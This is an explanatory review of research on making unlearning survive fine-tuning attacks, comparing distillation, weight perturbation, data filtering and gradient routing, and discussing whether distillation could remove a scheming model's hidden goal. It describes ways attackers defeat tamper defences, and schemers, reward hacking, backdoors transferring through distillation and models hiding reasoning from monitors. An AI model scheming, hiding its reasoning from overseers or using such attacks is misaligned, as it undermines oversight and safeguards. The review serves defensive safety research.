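Fabien Roger, who with Deeb had devised the test on twentieth-century events, found these results underwhelming. He had hoped that about 1% of the original training compute would give near-perfect robustness, but reaching even 50% robustness took around 30% of the compute needed to train from scratch, which he called "brutally expensive". He argued that a developer willing to use half the compute of retraining could use somewhat more for a full distillation into fresh weights, which is more robust and less risky.

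Foote replied that the percentages are useful for comparing levels of damage but shouldn't be taken as fixed compute requirements. A large developer may have faster ways to distil, and could start from a damaged copy of a smaller model. She and Roger were surprised that full distillation had taken about as much compute as training from scratch. Roger would have expected something like 10%. Foote suspected that the original models had trained for too short a time, which would make any repair seem to need a lot of compute by comparison. Another team member pointed out that the attack was very strong, so the robustness figures probably understate the protection against weaker attackers, and Roger agreed.

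The replies make it plausible that UNDO would cost a large developer less than 30%, but they don't show it. If the original models were undertrained, the right test is to repeat the experiment with better-trained ones. Roger suggested damaging only the weights that matter for the unwanted capability. The team thought this was promising for narrow facts, which a network often stores in a few places, but expected it to be harder for something like deception, which depends on many other skills.

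### Hazardous knowledge in a real model

Lee and colleagues also tested UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, using the biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP. WMDP comes with texts for the forget and retain sets, but the two sets differ in many ways besides their hazardous content. The researchers suspected that a model could learn to tell the sets apart by some incidental feature and still answer the test questions, so they had Google's Gemini Flash turn both sets into short questions and answers, which made them look much more alike.

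They applied MaxEnt or RMU, shrank the weights with $\alpha = 0.25$ without adding noise, and then distilled. The distillation data came mostly from educational web pages and Wikipedia, and most of the rest was conversations written by other chat models. For the relearning attack, they tried seven set-ups with different data, text lengths and learning rates, and reported the most damaging one for each method.

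UNDO slowed relearning in both biology and cybersecurity, with both unlearning methods. But accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. No other method was better on both in biology, while UNDO was only competitive in cybersecurity.

Lee and colleagues think Gemma-2-2B's MMLU accuracy didn't recover from heavier damage because the distillation was too short. They distilled on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the two trillion on which Gemma was originally trained. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the small language and arithmetic models needed about 35% and 20% of their training data to recover, which for Gemma would be 700 billion and 400 billion tokens.

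| α (with β = 0) | MMLU after distillation |
|---|---|
| Original model | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

MMLU questions have four options, so the model in the last row did no better than guessing. The explanation is reasonable, but it also means nobody has shown UNDO working well on a model of this size. Using the original training data might also have helped, but Lee and colleagues had to substitute public text.

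The result bears on Roger's hope for a version that needs little training. This repair used far less than 1% of the original data and still gave some extra resistance, but it reduced general knowledge by more than many developers would accept.

Because no noise was added, an obvious attack is to scale the weights back up. Before distillation, dividing the shrunken weights by 0.75 would restore the teacher exactly. Distillation then moves the weights, so the division would no longer be exact, but after such a short repair it might still recover much of the teacher. Three of the attack set-ups shrank the weights slightly further before fine-tuning, but none scaled them back up.

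### One learning rate is not a test

Alternatives to UNDO change the existing weights without a large repair afterwards, so they need much less compute. How well they resist relearning depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned nine unlearned or otherwise protected versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at five learning rates and counted the steps until each model answered more than 60% of the WMDP biology questions correctly.

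The table shows five of the nine. TAR (tamper-resistant safeguards) trains a model to withstand simulated attacks, and ELM is another unlearning method. NPO-SAM combines SAM with an unlearning loss that treats forget-set text as a bad answer. For models that didn't reach 60%, the table gives accuracy after 510 steps.

| Method | Accuracy before the attack | Rate 0.000001 | Rate 0.000005 | Rate 0.00003 |
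|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% | 126 steps | 66 steps |
| NPO-SAM | 27.5% | 45.6% | 73 steps | 63 steps |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 46.8% | 40 steps | 33 steps |
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% | 40 steps | 23 steps |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 steps | 33 steps | 20 steps |
| No unlearning | 48.2% | 93 steps | 30 steps | 10 steps |

Testing only the lowest rate would have suggested that TAR resists relearning almost completely, but five times that rate was enough to defeat it. At each of the three highest rates, all nine methods failed within 90 steps on average.

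Some of the improvement must be new learning, because the model that had never gone through unlearning also rose from 48.2% to over 60%. Comparing the methods with that model is therefore more informative than comparing them with the threshold. At the highest rate, that model needed 10 steps and the best of the nine methods needed 66, so no method added more than 56 steps to an attack. A separate model trained on filtered data took 126 steps at the highest rate and was still at 47.6% after 510 steps at a third of that rate.

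UNDO was not among the methods. Lee and colleagues searched over learning rates in their own attacks, which makes this particular mistake less likely, but an independent test of a large UNDO model would still be valuable.

### Making the model hard to train

Rosati and colleagues propose a different kind of defence, SpecDef, which leaves the model's knowledge in place and tries to make fine-tuning fail. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight of 2. SpecDef replaces this with a weight of 20,000 followed by a new weight of 0.0001, which gives the same output. If training then raises the new weight by 0.0001, the output doubles. The same change to the original weight would have raised the output by 0.005%. An attacker therefore has to take steps so small that training makes no meaningful progress, because larger steps would ruin the model.

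SpecDef scales up the directions in which a weight matrix stretches its input most. Multiplying the largest stretches by 10,000 made the unlearned Llama model collapse during further training at every learning rate tested, usually within about ten steps. A collapse counted as a successful defence. The change hardly affected ordinary use, and three optimisers designed to cope with uneven curvature didn't get around the defence when the multiplier was large enough.

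An attacker who knows about SpecDef can multiply the two weights together and get 2 back. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a more general limit. Even if the defender conceals the change, an attacker can split a layer that stretches its input by $M$ into $k$ layers that each stretch it by only $M^{1/k}$. For example, a layer that stretches its input by 10,000 becomes four layers that each stretch it by 10. This makes the model larger, but the added size grows only in proportion to $k$. Rosati and colleagues conclude that lasting protection has to come from something other than slowing down training.

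Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, also try to slow harmful fine-tuning, but argue that uneven curvature isn't enough. If the loss on harmful data falls steeply near the released weights, an attacker's first steps can still make rapid progress. Their method, BECON, therefore also tries to place the model on a plateau, where the gradient of the harmful loss, $\nabla L_H$, is small. A short step of length $\rho$ then reduces that loss by only about

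$$L_H(\theta) - L_H(\theta_{\text{step}}) \approx \rho\,\|\nabla L_H(\theta)\|$$

They report that models treated this way after unlearning resist relearning better. But their argument covers only the area around the released weights, and an attacker who gets off the plateau could find the capability largely intact beyond it. Testing a wide range of learning rates would be especially important here, because larger steps are a natural way to leave a plateau.

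### Choosing what to change

Other recent methods follow Roger's suggestion more closely and select what to change. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked at the directions in which a model's internal activations vary across the forget set. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and many texts share them. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the activations along these directions, and relearning attacks often reversed more than 90% of that change. Such attacks reversed much less of the change along minor directions.

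Their approximate formula for the share of the change that an attack reverses is

$$\text{recovery} \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma^2 t}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance along the direction, $t$ is the number of attack steps and $c$ is a constant. Suppose an attack has reversed 90% of the change along a dominant direction. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the formula gives a reversal of only 2.3%. The derivation treats the network as roughly linear, so the exact figures shouldn't be taken too seriously.

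Minor component unlearning (MCU) removes the dominant directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, which pushes the changes into the minor directions. It works best with CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations), a 2025 method by Sondej and Yang that removes dominant directions from the weight updates instead. The best results used MLP breaking, a base method that trains some layers to produce outputs unrelated to their original ones.

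The attack follows Deeb and Roger's test. After unlearning the whole forget set, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 80% of that set and tested the model on the other 20%. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Subject and method | Original | Unlearned | After the attack | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| Cybersecurity, MLP breaking + CIR | 57.6 | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
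| Cybersecurity, MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 57.6 | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |
| Biology, RMU | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 45.5 |
| Biology, MLP breaking + CIR | 64.0 | 22.1 | 29.7 | 64.8 |
| Biology, MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.0 | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.5 |

The original model scored 65.1% on MMLU, so the model in the last row of each group lost almost no general knowledge. After the attack, both scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. These are the best results here among methods that change the weights in place.

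Much of the benefit comes from CIR, since adding MCU to RMU without CIR lowered cybersecurity accuracy after the attack by less than a point. Xiao and colleagues also emphasise how much accuracy rises during the attack, and on cybersecurity MCU reduced that rise from 17.0 points to 5.7. About half of that reduction occurs because the model with MCU started at 25.9% instead of 20.2%, so the drop in final accuracy from 37.2% to 31.6% is the fairer measure. MCU's main setting, the number of directions to remove, must also be chosen carefully. With only two removed, the biology model recovered to 36.7% accuracy, more than it did without MCU.

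Rosati and colleagues didn't include CIR or MCU in their search, so their finding doesn't refute these results. The two attacks also measure different things, so a model could pass one and fail the other.

### Distance or location?

UNDO changes every weight, and doing more damage to the network makes it more resistant to relearning. Siddiqui and colleagues had also linked lasting unlearning to the distance between the original and unlearned weights. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distance Is Not Enough* that which weights move matters more than how far they move. A large random change can move the weights far from their original values but ruin the network.

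The method, forget-retain pruning (FRP), sets selected weights to zero, prioritising those whose incoming signal is much stronger on forget-set text than on retain-set text. It targets these weights because the correction to a weight during training is proportional to its incoming signal, so fine-tuning on ordinary text hardly changes a weight if that text hardly activates its input.

On cybersecurity questions, FRP lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct from 58.3% to 42.9%. Accuracy fell slightly further, to 41.7%, after an attacker fine-tuned the model only on retain data. With RMU, accuracy was 47.9% after unlearning and 55.2% after the attack. But FRP also lowered MMLU from 78.8% to 66.8%, a far greater loss than UNDO caused in Gemma. FRP's 42.9% is also well above guessing, so much of the knowledge was never removed.

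A retain-only attack is also too weak a test here, because someone who wants a hazardous capability will look for data about it. Chen and colleagues tried stronger attacks on TOFU, a set of questions about fictitious authors. They scored how readily a one-billion-parameter model reproduced the forgotten answers. When the attacker used both forget and retain data, that score rose from 0.055 to 0.104 with FRP and from 0.105 to 0.742 with RMU. A model that had never seen the facts reached 0.071. The strongest version of FRP again reduced general usefulness a lot, to 0.384 after unlearning, compared with 0.596 for the model that had never seen the facts.

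Their evidence that distance is a poor guide is stronger than their evidence for FRP. They compared 24 unlearned models, excluding those made with FRP and those that had collapsed. How far the weights had moved was almost unrelated to how much the attack restored (a rank correlation of −0.10). A score for whether the changes fell on the right weights predicted it much better (−0.74). This doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues' results, since UNDO repairs the network after moving its weights. But it suggests that uniform damage wastes compute, because distillation then has to repair many weights that had little to do with the unwanted capability. None of these studies tried damaging only the forget-critical weights and then distilling.

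### Use by developers

Companies already distil many of the models they release, and Lee and colleagues argue that applying unlearning to the teacher first would take little extra compute. They propose this step but name no developer that has taken it, and it is unclear whether any released model was made this way.

Companies typically distil a model before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, because post-training is cheaper on the smaller model and they can adjust it later without distilling again. To fit easily into this process, unlearning by distillation would have to work on the raw text predictor, before it has learned to refuse anything.

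Roger came to see UNDO as a useful test before full distillation in such a process. A full distillation takes a lot of compute, and the developer finds out only afterwards whether the unlearning was good enough. Running UNDO first, with perhaps 10% of that compute, could reveal a badly chosen forget set or a weak unlearning method before the developer commits to the full run.

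## Is this better than filtering the training data?

Lee and colleagues compare their students with an oracle, which is in effect a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Some students came close to the oracle, but a student has no obvious way to outperform it. A developer who could find every harmful passage before training should therefore filter, which also avoids training a second model. The case for distillation is that real filters make mistakes and developers may notice a problem only after training.

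### Does an unlearned teacher act as a filter?

Roger doubted that unlearning avoids the mistakes of a filter. He said RMU roughly makes a model produce noise when text looks harmful and behave normally otherwise. Such a model has to recognise harmful text, so it contains a hidden classifier. Roger argued that a developer might as well train an explicit classifier and use it to decide, for each token, whether the student should skip it, learn noise or copy the original teacher.

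Foote replied that removing harmful text doesn't change the teacher's answers to the remaining text, and those answers can leak information, as in the example of the hidden data centre. In her view, unlearning followed by distillation corresponds to ordinary training on filtered text, where no teacher can leak anything. Roger accepted the distinction but was about 60% sure that it wouldn't help with RMU, because an RMU teacher probably answers harmless text almost exactly as the original model does. Foote expected the small remaining differences to matter, but neither had tested this.

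Whether distillation is better than filtering may depend on the unlearning method. RMU tends to preserve whatever the original model's answers to harmless text reveal, whereas gradient difference and MaxEnt train the teacher on that text in the ordinary way. If the retain set contains "Acme's data centre is in Leeds", ordinary training pushes the teacher to give Leeds more probability and Cork less. This difference could help explain why RMU did worst in the arithmetic experiment, although its teacher had also forgotten less to begin with.

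A direct test would use a third teacher that outputs noise wherever the unlearned teacher does and the original model's probabilities everywhere else. If its student resisted relearning as well as the unlearned teacher's student, the small differences wouldn't matter, and a classifier could work as well.

### Labels and early checks

Another member of Foote's team pointed out that unlearning needed labels for less than 0.01% of the training data in the language experiment, whereas filtering requires classifying all of it. Roger answered that a classifier is also trained on a small labelled sample and then labels the rest automatically.

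Published filters support Roger on this. Rathi and Radford (2026) trained the classifier in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* on 8.2 million labelled tokens. That is about 0.02% of the roughly 36 billion training tokens their largest language model would have needed by the usual rule of 20 per parameter. Language models produced the labels, so nobody had to read millions of tokens. Unlearning has little advantage here unless the classifier makes many mistakes.

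The team also argued that a developer can test the unlearned teacher, correct it and distil only when it behaves as intended, whereas the effect of a filter is unknown until training ends. They added that some harmful capabilities come from combinations of harmless-looking knowledge, which are easier to recognise in a model's behaviour than in its training data.

Roger objected that unlearning is too shallow for this check to be reliable. A teacher may give useless answers to questions about weapons and still accurately predict the next word of a relevant scientific paper, and the student would learn from those predictions. So the developer would also have to check the teacher on training text, which Roger thought would be about as informative as checking whether a classifier flags the same text. Neither side had measured how well such checks predict what the finished student can relearn.

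### Filtering whole documents

In the largest of these filtering experiments, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without text related to biological threats. The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. The strict version deleted all of these, which removed 8.4% of documents from the main training data. A milder version kept those approved by a classifier trained on about 198,000 documents. Building and running the filter took at most 0.83% as much compute as training the language model.

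To test the models, O'Brien and colleagues revised the WMDP biology benchmark, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of its questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model scores each answer separately, without access to the others. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The milder filter applied the classifier only in roughly the last tenth of training, when the data contained more specialised text.

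| | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strict filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Milder filter at the end | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

Filtering removed nearly all the hazardous knowledge that could be measured in tests with the answer options hidden, and it had almost no effect on general ability. When the options were shown, the filtered models still scored about ten points above chance, possibly because the options still contained some clues.

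O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related papers, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning much better than models protected by circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its activations on harmful text. Circuit breaking also failed quickly under fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, but the same fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores.

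The attack used only one learning rate, 0.00002, so it is a less convincing test than its 10,000 steps suggest. In Rosati and colleagues' attacks, the model trained on filtered data lost its resistance much sooner at a higher learning rate, so a search over learning rates could well have found an attack that needed fewer than 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps isn't very many. They expect getting good data to be an attacker's main obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

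They also tried to improve on filtering by adding papers with false biological claims to the last stage of training. This resembles another of Roger's suggestions, to train a model from the start to predict harmful text badly. Adding the false papers didn't clearly improve on filtering and often raised the biology score, perhaps because the papers made the model more familiar with the subject's vocabulary.

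Filtering seems to work less well for general tendencies such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues found that models from an earlier study, trained on data filtered for harmful content, weren't consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, whereas being rude or compliant doesn't require knowing any particular fact.

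### Filtering single tokens

Harmful knowledge can appear in a few words of an otherwise useful document. Rathi and Radford point to GPT-2, which learned some basic French from short phrases that remained in its training data after most non-English text was filtered out. A filter that removes whole documents has to either discard much harmless text along with the harmful phrases or leave those phrases in.

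Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. In one version, loss masking, the medical tokens stay in the input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. The other version, removal, uses the same masking but replaces each medical token in the input with a placeholder.

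With token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams and wrote answers such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

The factor of 7,000 is probably less precise than it looks. The compute needed to train a model well grows roughly with the square of its size, so the largest model would have used about 870 times as much as the smallest. Unless Rathi and Radford also trained smaller unfiltered models, they must have extrapolated beyond their data to get 7,000. This hardly affects the comparison between token and document filtering, because the gap between them is so large.

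They also ran a relearning attack, using the learning rate that restored each model's medical ability fastest. At 1.8 billion parameters, restoring that ability took 13 times as much medical text after token removal as after RMU, 3 times as much after loss masking and only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. Document filtering therefore did much worse relative to unlearning than in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments. The subjects, filters and attacks all differed, so it is hard to say why.

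Adding even a few random classifier errors made filtering much less effective, and the best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. Rathi and Radford partly compensated by removing every token that looked at all suspicious. Larger models still learned most ordinary skills from the remaining text, though the more aggressive filters made them somewhat worse at everything. Classifiers worked nearly as well when trained on labels for whole documents or sentences, so a developer may not need to label single words.

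### Giving a capability its own weights

Gradient routing keeps the harmful text in the training data but controls which weights learn from it. The developer reserves some weights for the unwanted capability, trains the model and then deletes those weights. In its simplest form, the update for a training example $x$ is

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\; m(x) \odot \nabla L(x)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\nabla L(x)$ the gradient of the loss. The mask $m(x)$ contains a 1 for each weight that may learn from the example and a 0 for each weight that may not, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry.

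The method's main appeal is absorption, in which the reserved part of the model also learns related material that nobody labelled. One experiment in *Gradient Routing* confined what the model learned from the word "California" to a single number in its internal activations. That number also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although none of these words had been labelled. In a small model trained on children's stories, the method was better than filtering at removing stories about trees when only some of those stories had labels.

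Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a successor called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). It treats text in three ways:

| Label | Weights used to make predictions | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Harmless | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Uncertain | All | All |

Training on harmless text without the reserved weights prepares the model to work after those weights are deleted. Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM on a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units in each layer for Spanish. They deliberately left some of the Spanish text unlabelled. As the amount of unlabelled Spanish increased, filtering quickly became less effective at keeping Spanish out of the model, while SGTM's effectiveness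 declined more slowly. The SGTM model was slightly worse at English than the filtered one.

Gradient measurements showed that unlabelled Spanish mostly changed the reserved weights, probably because these weights already respond to Spanish and so receive most of the correction when the model trains on more of it. Less Spanish leaked into the other weights as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but all of these models are very small.

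Shilov and colleagues also trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. Their mild filter deleted only biology articles, and their strict filter also deleted medicine, chemistry and environmental science. An attacker needed 92 million tokens to restore biology knowledge after either SGTM or the strict filter, 85 million after the mild filter and 13 million after RMU. SGTM therefore resisted relearning about as well as filtering. It removed more biology knowledge than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge, but used about 6% more compute.

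### Which approach should a developer choose?

| | Labels needed | Compute | When the developer must recognise the harm | Evidence that removal lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearn-and-Distill (Lee and colleagues) | Under 0.01% of the training data | The original training, then about as many steps again | Before distillation | Up to 300 million parameters; the best students relearned almost as slowly as the oracle |
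| Document filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | About 198,000 documents for the classifier | One training run plus under 1% | Before training | 6.9 billion parameters; resisted 10,000 steps at one learning rate |
| Token filtering (Rathi and Radford) | 8.2 million tokens for the classifier | One training run plus a small classifier | Before training | 1.8 billion parameters; relearning took 13 times as much text as with RMU |
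| SGTM (Shilov and colleagues) | Some of the harmful and harmless text | One training run, about 6% slower | Before training | 254 million parameters; relearning took 7 times as much text as with RMU |

Filtering is better supported by evidence and needs less compute when the model is new and the danger is known in advance. Distillation makes more sense when the model already exists, especially if the developer was going to distil it anyway. UNDO can reduce the compute needed for the second training run, but it gives less protection.

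None of these experiments compares a realistic filter with Unlearn-and-Distill. The filtering studies use RMU or circuit breaking without distilling the result, and Lee and colleagues compare their students with a perfect filter. A fairer test would give both methods the same small set of labels and then test both models with the same attacks. It would show whether unlearning works better than a classifier on harmful text that the labels missed, which is the practical question behind Roger's argument.

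### When the prompt supplies the knowledge

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper from the forget set. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Models with circuit breaking did badly even with the abstract, because circuit breaking disrupts how a model processes text on the subject. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

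This was an easy test, since O'Brien and colleagues asked for questions that a non-expert could answer trivially with the abstract. It shows that the filtered models could answer simple questions about biology when given the relevant text, but not that they could plan an experiment from a collection of papers. O'Brien and colleagues add that someone who can find the right paper could also read it without the model. Rathi and Radford suspect that larger models could learn a removed skill from a few examples in the prompt, though they didn't test this.

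A company that keeps its weights private could benefit from this weakness by giving trusted users a model connected to a database of sensitive papers and everyone else the same model without the database.

Lee and colleagues didn't test their students this way. Given the same abstract, a student of a MaxEnt teacher might do worse than a filtered model because, unlike the filtered model, it has learned to give nearly uniform probabilities on forget-set text. But that would be suppression, which fine-tuning could probably undo.

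### When the model works it out again

A capable model might also reconstruct what it lacks from what it still knows. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) argues that an absolute guarantee is very difficult because a model can combine harmless facts and reasoning steps into harmful knowledge, but it reports no experiment of its own.

The usual tests of removal provide little evidence about whether a model can reconstruct the removed knowledge by reasoning. Deeb and Roger's test, for example, deliberately excludes such reconstruction because the test is meant to detect knowledge hidden in the weights.

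Lee and colleagues' arithmetic students kept addition and lost multiplication, but such a student could in principle still find 7 × 6 by adding six sevens. A simple test would be to let it write out its working and see whether its multiplication accuracy improves. A 300-million-parameter model might fail because it reasons badly, so the test would need larger models too.

One member of Lee's team replied that a model without the knowledge would need longer and more explicit reasoning, which a monitor could read and stop. Rathi and Radford make a similar point about classifiers that monitor a model's written reasoning. A critic in the discussion with Lee's team member worried that stopping such reasoning would favour models that hide it. The team member thought this would happen only if developers also trained the model on the monitor's decisions. Monitoring can't protect an open-weight model,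 though, because whoever runs the model can turn the monitor off.

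## Could distillation leave a misaligned goal behind?

Developers can filter out documents about viruses, but they don't know which documents would give a model an unintended goal. Ryan Greenblatt suggested another approach in *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* (June 2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. A developer who suspects that a very capable model has a misaligned goal would train a second model on its outputs. This student would be a weaker model, or one with fresh weights, that the developer trusts not to have such a goal. The developer hopes the student will learn the strong model's skills without also acquiring its goal.

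### Copying the work without the motive

Greenblatt's main example concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. This can teach a model to cheat, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. Greenblatt worries that a model trained this way could become a schemer, which behaves well only to protect a hidden goal. He proposes three steps:

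1. Fine-tune the strong model until it stops cheating on some collection of tasks. It may still be a schemer.
2. Have it do those tasks, and discard any attempts in which it still cheats.
3. Train the text predictor from which the strong model was made, in its state before reinforcement learning, on the remaining work.

He developed this independently of Lee and colleagues, but it resembles Unlearn-and-Distill. Both first change the teacher's behaviour, then distill that behaviour into weights that never had the problem.

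He is optimistic mainly because the developer can choose the inputs. The original training had to use whatever tasks produced a capable model, and discarding every attempt that involved some cheating might have removed much of what the model needed to learn. Once a capable model exists, it can produce good work on almost any tasks the developer picks.

Compute is another reason. Greenblatt expects that copying the results of reinforcement learning back into the original text predictor takes very little compute compared with the reinforcement learning itself, so a developer could try many versions. He is less sure how much compute distilling into fresh weights would take, and doesn't know, for instance, whether distillation could reproduce the text predictor behind GPT-4.5 with a fifth of the original compute.

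He also hopes, more speculatively, that the student might learn to predict what a range of possible schemers would do without becoming a single consistent schemer. Some of those schemers would have poor strategies, which would make them easier to catch. Further training on human work might then replace the imitation altogether.

Greenblatt also describes three serious ways distillation could fail. The teacher's work might contain sabotage too subtle for anyone to notice, perhaps planted deliberately. Even if the work is sound, it might contain so much information about the teacher that the student develops the same internal structure. Or whatever gave the teacher its goal might affect the student too. If training tends to turn any sufficiently capable model into a schemer, distillation won't help, and Greenblatt thinks that case may be hopeless. He calls techniques of this kind "mildly to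 moderately promising".

### What has to be true

The proposal works if four things hold:

1. The student has no misaligned goal at the start.
2. The teacher's work on the chosen inputs is enough to teach the skill.
3. On those inputs, the teacher answers as an equally skilled model without the goal would.
4. Becoming skilled doesn't itself give the student a misaligned goal.

Greenblatt considers the starting point safe if the student is a text predictor not much more powerful than those of 2025. It is harder to judge whether a misaligned goal affects the teacher's answers, because that depends on what the goal is.

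Suppose the teacher is an excellent programmer that would steal passwords if it were sure that nobody recorded its actions. If none of the tasks offers that chance, its programs may look like an honest programmer's. The goal then resembles a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the distillation data, and a student with fresh weights has little to learn it from. The goal might still transfer, though, because some language-model backdoors reached students that had matched the teacher's logits on ordinary prompts. A teacher that never acts on its goal may still give slightly different probabilities because of it.

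Suppose the teacher's goal is to get high ratings for its programs, whether or not they work. This goal affects nearly everything it writes, including which errors it mentions and how confidently it describes the result. The student can learn these habits while learning to program, and a filter removes only the examples that somebody recognises as a problem.

The hardest case is a teacher that does honest work in order to stay in use. Its answers could be identical to those of a model that wants to do the task well. In that case, the distillation data fit both motives, and the student's motive depends on its starting weights and on which kinds of solution training favours.

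One of the Unlearn-and-Distill researchers made a similar distinction when asked whether an aligned teacher would produce an aligned student. Their results weakly suggest that aligned behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, would transfer and might become harder to undo. But the researcher was unsure whether distillation would reliably transfer deeper properties, such as whether a model is scheming. Unlearn-and-Distill therefore supports the proposal only for behaviour. The researcher also warned that misalignment could emerge later if the developer continued training the student with reinforcement learning.

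### The simplicity argument

If an honest model and a schemer would both fit the training data, a preference for simple solutions might determine which one training produces. *Penalize Model Complexity Via Self-Distillation*, a forum post, argues that this preference would favour safety. In self-distillation, a student with the same design as its teacher learns from the teacher's predictions, and the developer can repeat the process with each new student as the next teacher. The post claims that every round makes the model simpler, so complicated power-seeking behaviour that doesn't help on the training data would probably disappear after several rounds.

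The post relies on a theorem from *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020). The theorem is about regression, which means fitting a curve to data points. Many curves come close to the points, so the method picks the one with the lowest complexity penalty among those whose average squared error is at most $\epsilon$.

The data can be broken down into separate patterns, from broad trends to rapid wiggles. Each fit keeps only part of every pattern. The share of pattern $k$ that survives is

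$$\frac{d_k}{d_k + c}$$

Here $d_k$ is large for patterns that the penalty treats as simple and small for complicated ones. The positive number $c$ depends on the allowed error. Self-distillation uses the fitted values as the new data, so the next fit shrinks every pattern again. After $n$ fits, the remaining share is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{d_k}{d_k + c_i}$$

Suppose a simple pattern has $d = 1$, a complicated one has $d = 0.1$, and $c$ stays at 0.1.

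| Fits | Simple pattern remaining | Complicated pattern remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 50% |
| 2 | 83% | 25% |
| 4 | 68% | 6% |
| 10 | 39% | 0.1% |

Relative to the original data, the simple pattern starts out about twice as strong as the complicated one and ends up nearly 400 times as strong. In the actual procedure, $c$ tends to grow as the fitted values shrink, so later rounds remove more. Mobahi and colleagues prove that the ratio between any two such patterns keeps growing, so the curve depends on fewer and fewer of them.

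The process ends once the average square of the fitted values is at most $\epsilon$, because a flat line at zero is then close enough and has the lowest possible penalty. In an example with 11 noisy points from a sine wave, self-distillation improved the curve, then flattened it too much, and the curve collapsed to zero after four fits.

Mobahi and colleagues also tried self-distillation on image classifiers, starting each run from random weights. Over more than ten rounds, accuracy on new images rose and then fell, in line with the theory.

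### From curves to goals

The theorem covers kernel regression. Training an extremely wide neural network can be mathematically equivalent to kernel regression, but Mobahi and colleagues caution that the equivalence may not be a good approximation for networks of ordinary width. Their image experiments are consistent with the theory but don't prove that it applies. The experiments measured accuracy and didn't test whether any particular hidden behaviour disappeared.

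Even if the theorem applied to language models, it wouldn't imply that a misaligned goal is complicated. In the regression problem, the penalty defines what counts as simple, but nobody has a similar formula for goals. "Do whatever gets a high score" may be simpler than a long list of things to do and avoid. In the forum discussion, one participant objects that power-seeking helps with a broad range of tasks. If so, it would affect many of the teacher's answers, and self-distillation might preserve it. Someone also suggests that self-distillation on ordinary prompts might make a chatbot resist prompts that get it to ignore its rules. Another person replies that following the prompt is the simplest behaviour, so it would survive.

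Rare but useful skills could also be among the first things the model loses. If a developer repeats self-distillation until a hidden goal disappears, the model might lose the ability to answer questions about an obscure programming language long before that. The developer can measure this loss but has no comparable way to measure the goal, and so doesn't know when to stop.

Accurate copying also weakens the effect. If the allowed error is zero, each round of the regression reproduces the same curve without simplifying it. If the error is very small, simplification takes many rounds. Greenblatt's proposal requires the student to keep nearly all of the teacher's skill, so the student must imitate the teacher closely, and a single round might simplify very little.

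A better reason than simplicity to expect unused machinery to disappear is that a student with fresh weights develops only the machinery that its training favors. One forum participant argues that if a backdoor is so well hidden that nobody can find an input on which it changes the answer, self-distilling the model would give the same result as self-distilling the original without the backdoor. But a student whose starting weights already contain the machinery may keep it, as in Lee and colleagues' experiment with the oracle.

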